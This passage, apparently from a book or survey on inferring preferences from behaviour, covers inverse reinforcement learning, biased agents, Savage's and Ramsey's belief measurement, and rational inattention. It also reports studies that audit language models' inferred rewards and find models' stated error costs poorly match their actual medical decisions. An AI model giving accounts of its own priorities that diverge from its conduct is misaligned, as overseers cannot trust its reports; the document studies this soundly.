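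The prior can include knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that peaks at zero if most states probably have no reward, and one that favours very high and very low rewards if the agent is probably heading for one of a few goals. For simulated adventure games, they used a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards, and recovered the rewards more accurately than with priors that treated every state separately. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their method. When the agent's policy is optimal and the observer has seen all of it, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that peaks sharply at zero.

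A task with 1,000 states has 1,000 unknown rewards, far too many for the observer to list every combination. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from the posterior, with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Start from a random reward function and compute the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, one small step away.
3. Check whether the old policy is still the best one. If not, revise it, which usually takes only a few steps.
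4. Move to the new reward function if its posterior is higher. If its posterior is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one, and otherwise stay put. Then return to step 2.

Over a long run, the algorithm visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the reward functions it visits approximates the posterior mean. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later sampler that scales better and works with continuous states.

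Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states. They simulated one agent that stopped learning just before finding the best policy, and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and acting on them lost less reward. Neither agent followed the logit rule exactly, so the method can tolerate some error in the likelihood. But both agents were nearly optimal, and the observer knew exactly how the environment worked.

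The posterior can also guide an assistant that acts on someone's behalf. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the assistant minimises its expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward function, because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. In the example, the average rewards are 1.13 for the café and 1.87 for the restaurant. After discounting, the café is worth 1.02 and the restaurant 1.51, so the assistant should choose the restaurant. Averaging only makes sense if a unit of reward means the same under both hypotheses, which the fixed *α* ensures here.

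The method assumes that the agent already tries to maximize its reward and that its policy does not change. A newcomer to a city violates both conditions. She may try a bad restaurant once to see what it is like, and the observer would count the visit as evidence that she likes it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that start out choosing badly and improve with practice. It proves guarantees for several inference algorithms and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

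### Probabilities for whole routes

A choice rule applied one action at a time can give odd predictions about a whole plan. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver with three equally good routes. The road forks at the start. One branch goes straight to the destination and the other forks again into two routes. An action-based rule splits the probability evenly at each fork, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip the forks come in a different order, so the same routes get different probabilities.

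Ziebart and colleagues apply the logit rule to whole routes instead:

*P*(route) ∝ exp(*θ* · *f*(route)).

Here *f* lists a route's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and *θ* contains the weight on each. Equally good routes now get equal probabilities.

Ziebart and colleagues derive this formula by requiring that the predicted routes have the same average features as the routes drivers took. If drivers average two left turns per trip, the predicted routes must too. Many distributions over routes meet this requirement, and they choose the one with the maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the requirement allows. To find the weights, a program starts with a guess, predicts the average features, and compares them with the real averages. If it predicts too many left turns, it lowers their weight and tries again. The result is the set of weights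 that makes the observed routes most probable, which is also the peak of the posterior if the prior is flat.

The prediction can be good even if the weights are wrong. A route's reward depends only on its features, so a program whose routes match the average features of the drivers' routes also matches their average reward, whatever the drivers care about.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS data covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described the road network with over 300,000 segments and 22 features, fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The most likely route under the maximum entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route. The figure was 77.7% for the best version of the action-based rule and 72.4% for predicting the fastest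 route.

The maximum entropy model has a small advantage over the action-based rule on this measure, but on average it gave almost three times as much probability to the route the driver took. That would help an assistant that plans around several possible routes.

Applying the logit rule to whole routes brings back the red bus/blue bus problem. If two of the three routes differ only in the last block, the driver may think of them as one route and take the direct branch half the time. The action-based rule then happens to predict better. So the choice between these likelihoods depends on how people group their options, which the road map doesn't show.

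### Putting biases into the likelihood

All these likelihoods treat mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If someone wants to quit smoking but smokes every day, the observer will infer that they prefer to smoke, and more days of data will only make the observer more confident. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addresses this by including false beliefs and temptation in the model of how the agent chooses.

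They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* controls how impatient the agent is. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent would rather take $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100, because the choice is now between $100 immediately and $110 the next day.

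In their main scenario, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café but stops at a donut branch on the way. Her route makes little sense whichever place she prefers, because she neither continues to the café nor goes to the other donut branch, which was closer to where she started.

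Discounting can explain it. Suppose a donut gives her 6 units of pleasure immediately and 4 units of displeasure one step later, while the café gives her 3 units of pleasure immediately and 3 more one step later. These numbers are invented, and *k* = 1. At the start, the nearer donut branch is three steps away and worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70. The café is six steps away and worth 3/7 + 3/8 = 0.80, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, a donut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4, and the café, two steps further on, is worth 1.75.

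Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts what she would do at the door, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the second donut branch.

The observer doesn't know what kind of agent she is watching, so Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise, and type, which can be naive, sophisticated, or time-consistent. They give each part a uniform prior, compute the probability of the observed steps for every combination of values on a grid, and use Bayes' rule to infer all the parts jointly.

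The program infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. If the noodle shop is on Beth's route and turns out to be closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. In the posterior, a high utility for the noodle shop appears only in combination with a belief that it was open.

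Taking biases into account can reverse the conclusion about what someone prefers. Evans and colleagues gave their program three walks by one agent, who went to the donut shop twice and once took a detour like Beth's to the café. A version of the program that ignored time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. The full program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the priors. The probability is higher if the observer starts by considering very erratic behaviour less likely.

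Someone has to specify which biases the method considers. An observer who leaves out temptation misjudges Alice's preferences, and one who includes too many possible biases may find that the walks fit almost any preference.

### How people infer each other's preferences

Evans and colleagues invented Alice and Beth, so there were no true preferences to check their program's answers against. They compared the answers with people's judgements instead, assuming that people are good at working out what others want in familiar situations.

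In one experiment, 120 people first saw walks suggesting that the agent preferred the café, and then saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They rated several explanations of the route, and the highest rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the routes without any background and wrote their own explanations. The program and the people ranked the same three explanations as the most plausible. Both rated false beliefs and simple preferences as more likely than time inconsistency, which fits the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range.

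In a third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two visits to the donut shop. Evans and colleagues report that 54% inferred a preference for the café, close to the program's 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Still, it suggests that many people were not just counting visits, since the donut shop got more of them.

Other psychologists have found a closer match between people's inferences and Bayesian models. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people an animated figure moving through a simple maze with three possible goals. They stopped the animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. People's answers closely followed a model that assumed the figure was taking a reasonably efficient path. The model had to allow for changes of goal,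 because people quickly revised their answers when the figure turned back.

In *People Learn Other People's Preferences Through Inverse Decision-Making* (2017), Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp studied how people infer preferences from single choices. Participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A choice is stronger evidence when the chooser gives up more to make it. For example, someone who gives up two other attractive things to get a chocolate bar probably likes chocolate more than someone who gets the other things as well. The rankings agreed with a model that infers preferences by inverting a choice rule, and a later experiment found that people did not expect choosers to be perfect maximisers.

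These experiments support the view that people reason backwards from choices to preferences, using something like a noisy choice rule. They are weaker evidence that the inferences are correct. An animated figure has no real goal to check people's inferences against, and the programs could be built on the same mistaken assumptions about behaviour that people make. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

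### Inferring a reward function for a language model

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They used small models whose training they controlled, so, unlike Evans and colleagues, they knew which reward they were trying to recover.

They trained a copy of each baseline model with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. A separate program scored how toxic each text was, and less toxic text received a higher reward. A penalty kept each copy from becoming too different from the original. On a set of high-risk prompts, between 12% and 26% of the baseline models' continuations were toxic, and training reduced this to 2% or less for most models.

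The inference uses only pairs of texts. For each prompt, the trained model and the baseline each write a continuation of about 20 tokens, and the observer assumes that the trained model's continuation is the preferred one. The reward of a text is *θ* · *φ*, where *φ* is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text, and *θ* contains an unknown weight for each number. Each weight has a normal prior centred on zero, and the likelihood is the logit rule applied to the rewards of the two texts. Because the exact posterior is too hard to calculate, Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They process the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

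The inferred reward scored the trained model's text higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Many pairs probably contained two harmless texts, which would limit the accuracy of any measure of toxicity. The reward was better at telling toxic text from non-toxic text. Given one of each, it would score the non-toxic text higher 83% of the time for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. When Bou and colleagues repeated the procedure with a reward for helpfulness, the accuracy on pairs was 73% for both models.

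They also claim that the five rounds greatly reduced the ambiguity about the reward. Their measure is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, which fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. But if there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B's internal representation, the variance of a typical weight fell by only about 29%. Accuracy on pairs did not improve (76% with one round and 75% with five).

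Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the observer uses the data all at once or in batches, so the narrowing must come from extra data or from the approximation. The approximation is a particular concern because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights but not how that sum is divided between them. The true posterior is then a long ridge, along which one weight rises as the other falls. Two separate normal distributions cannot represent this ridge. They typically cover only a small part of it, which makes the weights look much better determined than they are.

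Bou and colleagues also checked whether the posterior shows when the inferred reward is unreliable. The uncertainty about a text's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data. This is reassuring, but it follows largely from the design, because when the reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, the uncertainty grows as the numbers in *φ* move away from their average.

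A more informative test added irrelevant keywords to some of the prompts. Given one continuation of an altered prompt and one of a normal prompt, an observer using only the uncertainty about the reward could tell which was which 86–88% of the time. Using only the toxicity score, the observer would be right 55–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An observer can therefore use the posterior to detect unusual inputs that are hard to detect from the text's toxicity alone.

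Finally, they trained the baseline model again with the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the original reward. This is the best evidence that the later rounds helped. It also shows that accuracy on pairs is not enough, because a reward may rank ordinary texts well but give high scores to nonsense, which reinforcement learning will then train the model to write.

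The reward that Bou and colleagues recover summarises how one episode of training changed a model's short continuations of a certain kind of prompt. This is narrower than what language models are "truly trying to achieve", which they present their framework as a way to verify. Tendencies that the baseline and the trained model share mostly cancel out when the observer compares their texts, so the reward would not reflect a preference that both models had. The trained model also never chose between the two texts. It wrote one, and the observer assumed it would have rejected the other.

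The method also needs a version of the model from before the training, and the strongest check compared the result with a reward the researchers already knew. An auditor of another company's finished model might have neither. She could still compute a posterior from the model's outputs, but she would have to choose the comparison texts herself, and a different choice could lead her to infer a different reward.

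## Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

If a man drinks from a poisoned glass, he may think it contains water, or he may want to die. Suppose leaving the glass alone has a utility of 0. In the first case, if water is worth 1 to him, death is worth −1,000, and he thinks the chance of poison is 1 in 10,000, drinking has an expected utility of about 0.9. In the second, if death is worth 1 to him and he is certain the glass contains poison, drinking has an expected utility of 1.

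Bayes' rule would hardly help an observer choose between these accounts, because both predict that he will drink. She would probably conclude that he made a mistake, because she knows that most people want to live. She may have no such knowledge about an unfamiliar kind of agent.

### Measuring beliefs with bets

In an essay written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to recover beliefs and utilities together from choices among bets. A simplified version has three steps:

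1. Find an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not. Offer him either $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or the reverse. If he has no preference between these bets, he must give heads a probability of ½, because otherwise he would want the $100 on the likelier side.
2. Use the coin to measure utilities, as with the gambles on tea and water. If nothing is worth 0 and $100 is worth 1, a sum he likes exactly as much as the bet on the coin is worth 0.5. More coin tosses give the sums worth 0.25, 0.75 and so on.
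3. Use the utilities to measure other beliefs. Offer him $100 if the glass contains poison and nothing if it doesn't. If he likes this bet as much as a sum with a utility of 0.25, he gives poison a probability of 0.25.

An observer can infer a person's probabilities from their preferences without quoting a probability or asking for one. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage generalized this idea in a theorem about acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they rank acts by expected utility, using exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

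However, these methods assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which is false in the case of the poisoned glass. If the man knows about the poison and plans to drink it, $100 is no use to him in the state where the bet pays. He will value the bet at nothing, just as he would if he were sure that the glass contained water.

The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a 1971 letter to Savage. In his example, a man's wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss, and he bets on her survival because he would hardly enjoy the money if she died. Savage's method implies that the man considers her survival more likely than heads.

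With invented numbers, suppose he gives her a 50% chance of surviving, and $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and a bet that pays $100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, a ratio of four to one. An observer who assumes the money is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he gives her an 80% chance of surviving.

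Observing more bets would not correct the mistake. Each state contributes *P*(*s*) × *u*(outcome, *s*) to the expected utility of an act, where *P*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *u*(outcome, *s*) is the utility of the act's outcome in that state. If the observer doubles the probability of one state relative to another and halves the utility of every outcome there, the products keep the same proportions, so the choices don't change. The husband doesn't violate Savage's axioms, since he prefers more money to less whether his wife lives or dies. The axioms can ensure that he ranks outcomes the same way in every state, but not that the differences between outcomes matter equally to him in every state.

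### Options the agent did not notice

An agent may also not realize that an option is available, like a guest who takes tea because they haven't noticed the coffee pot behind the kettle. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay show how to infer some preferences in such cases by assuming that removing an option the agent didn't notice doesn't change which other options it notices.

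A traveller looks only at the first three hotels on a booking page. The page lists hotels A, B, C and D in that order, and she books A. When C sells out, D moves up to third place, and she books D. On the usual reading she has contradicted herself, because A and D were both available each time, yet she chose A first and D later.

Masatlioglu and colleagues conclude instead that she prefers A to C. Removing C changed her choice, so she must have noticed it, and she booked A when she could have had C. In general, if an agent chooses *x* from a menu but chooses something else when another option *y* is removed, the agent noticed *y* and prefers *x* to it. The observer doesn't need to know that the traveller stops after three hotels. If the observer has data on choices from every menu, some ranking and some pattern of attention of this kind fit the data if and only if the preferences inferred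 this way never form a cycle.

The method infers less than standard revealed preference does. If removing an option doesn't change the agent's choice, the agent may have considered and rejected it or never noticed it. An agent that notices everything and always follows one ranking never changes its choice when a rejected option disappears, so the method infers no preferences from its choices. To infer such an agent's preferences, an observer needs separate evidence of what it noticed.

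Limited attention of this kind can explain the decoy effect, which Kops and Tsakas's model of misreading could not. When the shop removes the decoy, the shopper switches from the cheaper beer to the better one. She therefore noticed the decoy and, as expected, preferred the cheaper beer to it. She may have overlooked the better beer while the decoy was there, or the cheaper beer once the decoy was gone. These explanations imply opposite rankings of the two beers.

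### Judging mistakes by what the agent could have known

Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data do not separate utilities from perceptions. Bayesian revealed preference addresses this with richer data, which record how often the agent takes each action in each true state of the world. It tests whether the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. The observer does not have to use Bayes' rule herself.

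Suppose an inspector checks machine parts, half of which are faulty. He rejects 80% of the faulty parts and 30% of the sound ones, and accepts the rest. Rejecting a faulty part is worth *x* to him, accepting a sound part is worth 1, and mistakes are worth 0. The table shows what happens to 100 parts.

| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 | 15 |
| Accepted | 10 | 35 |

The observer doesn't know what the inspector noticed about each part, but she can check whether he made good use of it. If he had accepted all the parts he rejected, he would have lost 40*x* and gained 15, so rejecting them was better only if 40*x* ≥ 15, which means *x* ≥ 0.375. If he had rejected all the parts he accepted, he would have gained 10*x* and lost 35, so accepting them was better only if 10*x* ≤ 35, or *x* ≤ 3.5.

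Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin introduced this condition in 2015 and called it "no improving action switches". An agent satisfies it if it could not do better by replacing one action with another every time it took the first. In symbols, for every action *a* that it takes and every alternative *b*,

Σ *P*(*s* given *a*) × (*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers every state *s*, and *P*(*s* given *a*) is how often the state is *s* when the agent takes *a*. For the inspector, this probability is 40/55 for a faulty part when he rejects it.

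An agent can fail this test. If the inspector rejected 30% of the faulty parts and 80% of the sound ones, *x* would have to be both at least 2.67 and at most 0.29, so no value would fit.

The inspector's mistakes allow the observer to estimate his utilities. If he made no mistakes, any positive *x* would fit, because switching actions could never improve his results. If he rejected the same share of faulty parts as sound ones, he would be acting as if he had learned nothing about them, and he would be willing to accept some parts and reject others only if *x* were exactly 1.

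The range also depends on the assumption that the inspector knows, before looking, that half the parts are faulty. Suppose he wrongly thinks that 80% are, and updates correctly from there. His odds that a part is faulty are then always four times what the records imply, so his choices fit values of *x* between 0.094 and 0.875. An inspector whose real *x* is 0.2 could make exactly these choices, and the observer would exclude the true value. As with Aumann's husband, a stronger belief in one state can have the same effect on choices as higher stakes in that state.

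### When learning more is not worth the effort

The inspector's mistakes may be reasonable if looking more closely takes time. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, ask which patterns of mistakes could come from an agent that weighs the cost of information against its benefits. They don't assume any particular cost. To test whether an agent does this, the observer needs to watch it make several kinds of decision with different stakes.

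Suppose the inspector handles cheap parts, where each correct decision is worth $1, and expensive parts, where each is worth $10. He judges 90% of the cheap parts and 60% of the expensive ones correctly, and is equally accurate with faulty and sound parts of each kind. He earns an average of $0.90 on a cheap part and $6 on an expensive one, or $6.90 for one of each. If he had swapped how closely he inspected the two kinds, he would have earned $0.60 and $9, or $9.60. The total effort would have been the same, so no cost of information can justify what he did.

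Caplin and Dean call the condition he violates "no improving attention cycles". Let *V*(*j*, *k*) be the highest expected utility the agent could get in decision problem *k* with the information it gathered in problem *j*. For any list of problems, numbered 1 to *n*, the condition is

*V*(1, 1) + *V*(2, 2) + … + *V*(*n*, *n*) ≥ *V*(2, 1) + *V*(3, 2) + … + *V*(1, *n*).

The left side is what the agent achieved, and the right side is what it could have achieved by passing its information around the list. Costs are the same on both sides, so they cancel. Some cost of information explains the agent's behaviour if and only if the action and attention conditions both hold.

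The observer can then also estimate the cost of accuracy. If the inspector had been right about 60% of the cheap parts and 90% of the expensive ones, he would have passed. The higher accuracy would have been worth an extra $0.30 on a cheap part, where he didn't choose it, and an extra $3 on an expensive part, where he did. Its extra cost must therefore be between $0.30 and $3 per part.

People often behave like the inspector who passes, at least in simple tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, Caplin and Dean (2014) report experiments in which subjects adjusted their attention in response to the incentives, as the theory requires.

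### The same test in another form

The attention condition resembles GARP, since both rule out certain cycles, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) prove that it is a special case of GARP. The agent chooses information instead of groceries, and the cost of information replaces the cost of a bundle. A bundle with more of every good corresponds to more accurate information, where one source is more accurate than another if adding noise to the first would produce the second. In Afriat's setting the observer knows the prices and tries to recover the utilities, whereas here the observer knows the utilities and tries to recover the cost of information.

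The attention condition is stricter than GARP. In Afriat's inequalities, the multiplier *λ* (the worth of an extra dollar) can differ from week to week, but the attention condition requires it to stay the same. If the inspector were 90% accurate on cheap parts and 60% accurate on expensive ones, his choices would satisfy GARP, because he may have been tired when he inspected the expensive parts and had less attention to give. The attention condition excludes this explanation by assuming that the same effort is always equally hard for him.

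Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy applied the tests to image classifiers in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021). The true state was what a picture showed, such as a truck, ship or cat, and the action was the label the classifier gave it. They tested five classifier designs in groups of 20 with different training lengths, and every group passed. They also fitted utilities and information costs to classifiers trained on noisy images, and used these estimates to predict a classifier's accuracy at a noise level they had left out. The largest error for any type of picture was 5.9 percentage points.

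The predictions are useful because they let researchers avoid training another classifier, but passing the test means little here. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy did not know the classifiers' utilities, so they let the computer choose them. Any group of reasonably accurate classifiers will then pass, because the computer can assign each one a positive utility for correct labels and zero for wrong ones, with higher utilities for the more accurate classifiers. Differences in training then look like differences in the utility the classifiers get from correct labels.

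The fitted utilities were also unstable. For one design, the simplest utility function that passed assigned about 171 to recognising a truck and 1.4 to recognising a ship, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy interpret as giving trucks priority. When they reduced the training step size more slowly, the same design had utilities of about 12 for trucks and 146 for ships.

### Asking a language model for its probabilities

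An observer can ask a language model directly for the probability. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to find out how models weigh different medical errors. The paper tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, a childhood fever or a condition that makes infants cry.

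For each patient, one prompt asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. A separate prompt asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. Yamin and colleagues treated the result as one of three actions, which were to diagnose the condition, to rule it out, or to defer. If *p* is the reported probability, the expected costs are

- (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP for diagnosing the condition, where *c*_FP is the cost of a false positive;
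- *p* × *c*_FN for ruling it out, where *c*_FN is the cost of a false negative;
- *c*_defer for deferring.

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative a loss of 4, and deferring a loss of 0.5. The model should rule the condition out when its probability *p* is below 12.5%, diagnose it when *p* is above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues inferred the losses from the model's decisions by assuming that it follows the logit choice rule, under which actions with lower expected loss are more likely. Because the scale of the noise is unknown, they interpreted only the ratios between losses.

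They then calculated how often a model took the action implied by its reported probability and fitted costs. They also asked the models directly what costs they would use, and repeated the decision prompts with one of three additions: a reference probability calculated from patient records or from a model built by clinicians, the probability the language model had itself reported, or a set of costs to follow. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched.

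| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its ordinary decisions | Fitted costs, own probability in prompt | Fitted costs, reference probability in prompt | Fitted costs, required costs in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 76.7 |
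| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 73.7 |

The models' stated costs described their decisions poorly. The models often exaggerated how much worse they treated a false negative than a false positive. Asking again with a specific patient in view did not reliably make the stated costs more accurate. The comparison favours the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the decisions, but the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is probably too large for this to explain.

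The middle columns are harder to interpret as evidence of consistent goals. A model that deferred on every patient would match perfectly with a deferral cost of zero, just as a shopper who always splits her budget evenly satisfies GARP. Some of the models almost always deferred in their ordinary decisions, and their fitted deferral costs were close to zero.

Yamin and colleagues also examined whether a user could change the costs that a model acted on. When the prompt specified costs, the fitted ratios usually moved towards them, but often too little or too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot. Some ratios moved the wrong way, most often with DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-5, this happened to 12.5% of ratios with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. A hospital that told a model to treat missed cases as more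 serious could therefore make it treat them as less serious.

The fitted costs were somewhat useful for predicting how much a prompt would help. For each set of required costs, Yamin and colleagues calculated how much the total cost of errors would fall if the model adopted those costs and kept its reported probabilities. The correlation between this predicted improvement and the actual one was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when they used the costs fitted to the model's decisions after the prompt. They take this as support for separating beliefs from preferences, though the 0.91 is less impressive because those costs were fitted to the same decisions whose results they predict.

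The separation worked badly when Yamin and colleagues changed the probabilities instead. If a model's costs stayed fixed, better probabilities should have improved its decisions by a predictable amount, but the correlation between the predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. The models deferred less once the prompt contained a probability, and refitting the costs to account for this raised the correlation to 0.75. Yamin and colleagues conclude that supplying a probability also changes the model's effective preferences.

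### Whether the reported probability drives the choice

The conclusion about preferences depends on the assumption that the probability a model reports is the belief behind its decision. But the model gives the probability and the decision in response to separate prompts, and it may not use the same estimate for both, even if it has beliefs.

Yamin and colleagues tested how much their fitted cost ratios depended on the exact probabilities the models reported. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio for ordinary decisions by at most 2.5%. Averaging five probability reports for each patient changed it by less than 2%. When they asked for the probability in a prompt that also specified costs, most of the fitted ratios stayed similar, though Llama's changed more.

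They also tested whether the reported probability contains all the information about the patient that the decision reflects. If the patient's true condition helps to predict the model's decision even after accounting for the reported probability, the model must have used something that it left out of its report. For every model except Llama, the simple question about probability did better on this test than the version with costs, so they used the simple question for their main results.

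These checks make it unlikely that random errors in the reports distort the results much, but they cannot detect a consistent bias. Suppose a model rules a condition out when it reports a probability below 12.5% and diagnoses it above 50%, so that it appears to treat a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive. If the odds it acts on are always twice the odds it reports, the real thresholds are 22% and 67%, and it treats a false negative as only 1.5 times as bad. The model's reports and decisions are the same whether or not the reports are biased. The information test would not reveal the bias either, because doubling the reported odds gives the real ones.

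The prompts that included the model's own probability provide better evidence on this question. If a model had already been acting on that probability, repeating it should have made little difference, but the fitted error weights changed substantially and the models became more decisive. The number in the prompt may have changed how they weighed the errors, as Yamin and colleagues believe, or their earlier decisions may have relied on a different estimate or none.

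An observer can reduce this uncertainty by always stating the probability, as experimenters do with the odds of a lottery. If the models accept the stated figure, she has better reason to attribute their remaining differences to how they weigh the possible errors. But doctors who describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis don't usually give a probability, and the models made different trade-offs when nobody gave one.

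## Why behaviour alone does not settle the preferences

An observer could watch an agent until she knew exactly what it would do in every situation and still not know what it wants. Some of the remaining uncertainty makes no practical difference, and some of it disappears when she watches the agent in a new environment. But if she doesn't know how well the agent pursues its goals, she can't work out what they are just by watching it.

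### Ambiguity that is harmless or temporary

Doubling every reward is like changing the unit of utility, and does not change which choice is best. Neither does adding a reward that a later penalty cancels. For example, suppose the woman who passed a café one step away and walked down an empty street to a restaurant two steps away has a discount factor of 0.9. The observer could add a reward of 0.9 for stepping into the street and a penalty of 1 for the next step. Because the penalty comes one step later, it counts as 0.9 at the corner and cancels the reward.

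Ng, Harada and Russell described this change, called potential shaping, in 1999. It replaces the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ gives each state any number the observer likes. In the example, Φ is 1 for the street and 0 everywhere else. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons between courses of action.

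Other ambiguity shrinks when the agent's circumstances change. The woman's walk showed that the restaurant's reward was at least 1.11 times the café's, but it could have been a hundred times as high. Suppose roadworks then lengthen the route to the restaurant by different amounts on different days. If she still goes there when it is five steps away but picks the café when it is six, the ratio must be between 1.52 and 1.69.

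*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward function inferred from an agent's behaviour in sufficiently different environments will also work in new ones, even if the observer never identifies it completely. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner changes the other agent's environment to find out more about that agent's rewards.

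All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

### Splitting behaviour into rewards and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They treat an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever process turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and bad habits. If *π* is the agent's behaviour in every possible situation, then

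*p*(*R*) = *π*.

They assume that the observer already knows *π* perfectly. Her problem is to work backwards to *p* and *R*.

Suppose Nora always takes the cake when her canteen offers cake and fruit. She may like cake better and be good at getting what she likes, or she may want the fruit and be bad at resisting sugar. Cake has the higher reward in the first case and fruit in the second, but her planner, the process that turns rewards into choices, also differs, so she takes the cake in both cases.

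Any reward function fits Nora's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. For example, a reward function might give the highest reward to eating the napkin. A planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and outputs exactly what Nora does would still turn this one into her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the result is a problem for anyone who wants to help her. If the observer can't rule out any reward function, then whatever Nora's assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

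The table compares two ordinary explanations of Nora's behaviour with three that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| Explanation | Rewards | Planner | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake | Cake above fruit | Usually gets her what she wants | Bring cake |
| She gives in to temptation | Fruit above cake | Weak when sugar is in sight | Hide the cake |
| Fixed habit | Zero for everything | Does what Nora does, whatever the rewards | Nothing matters to her |
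| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | Help her do what she already does |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Stop her |

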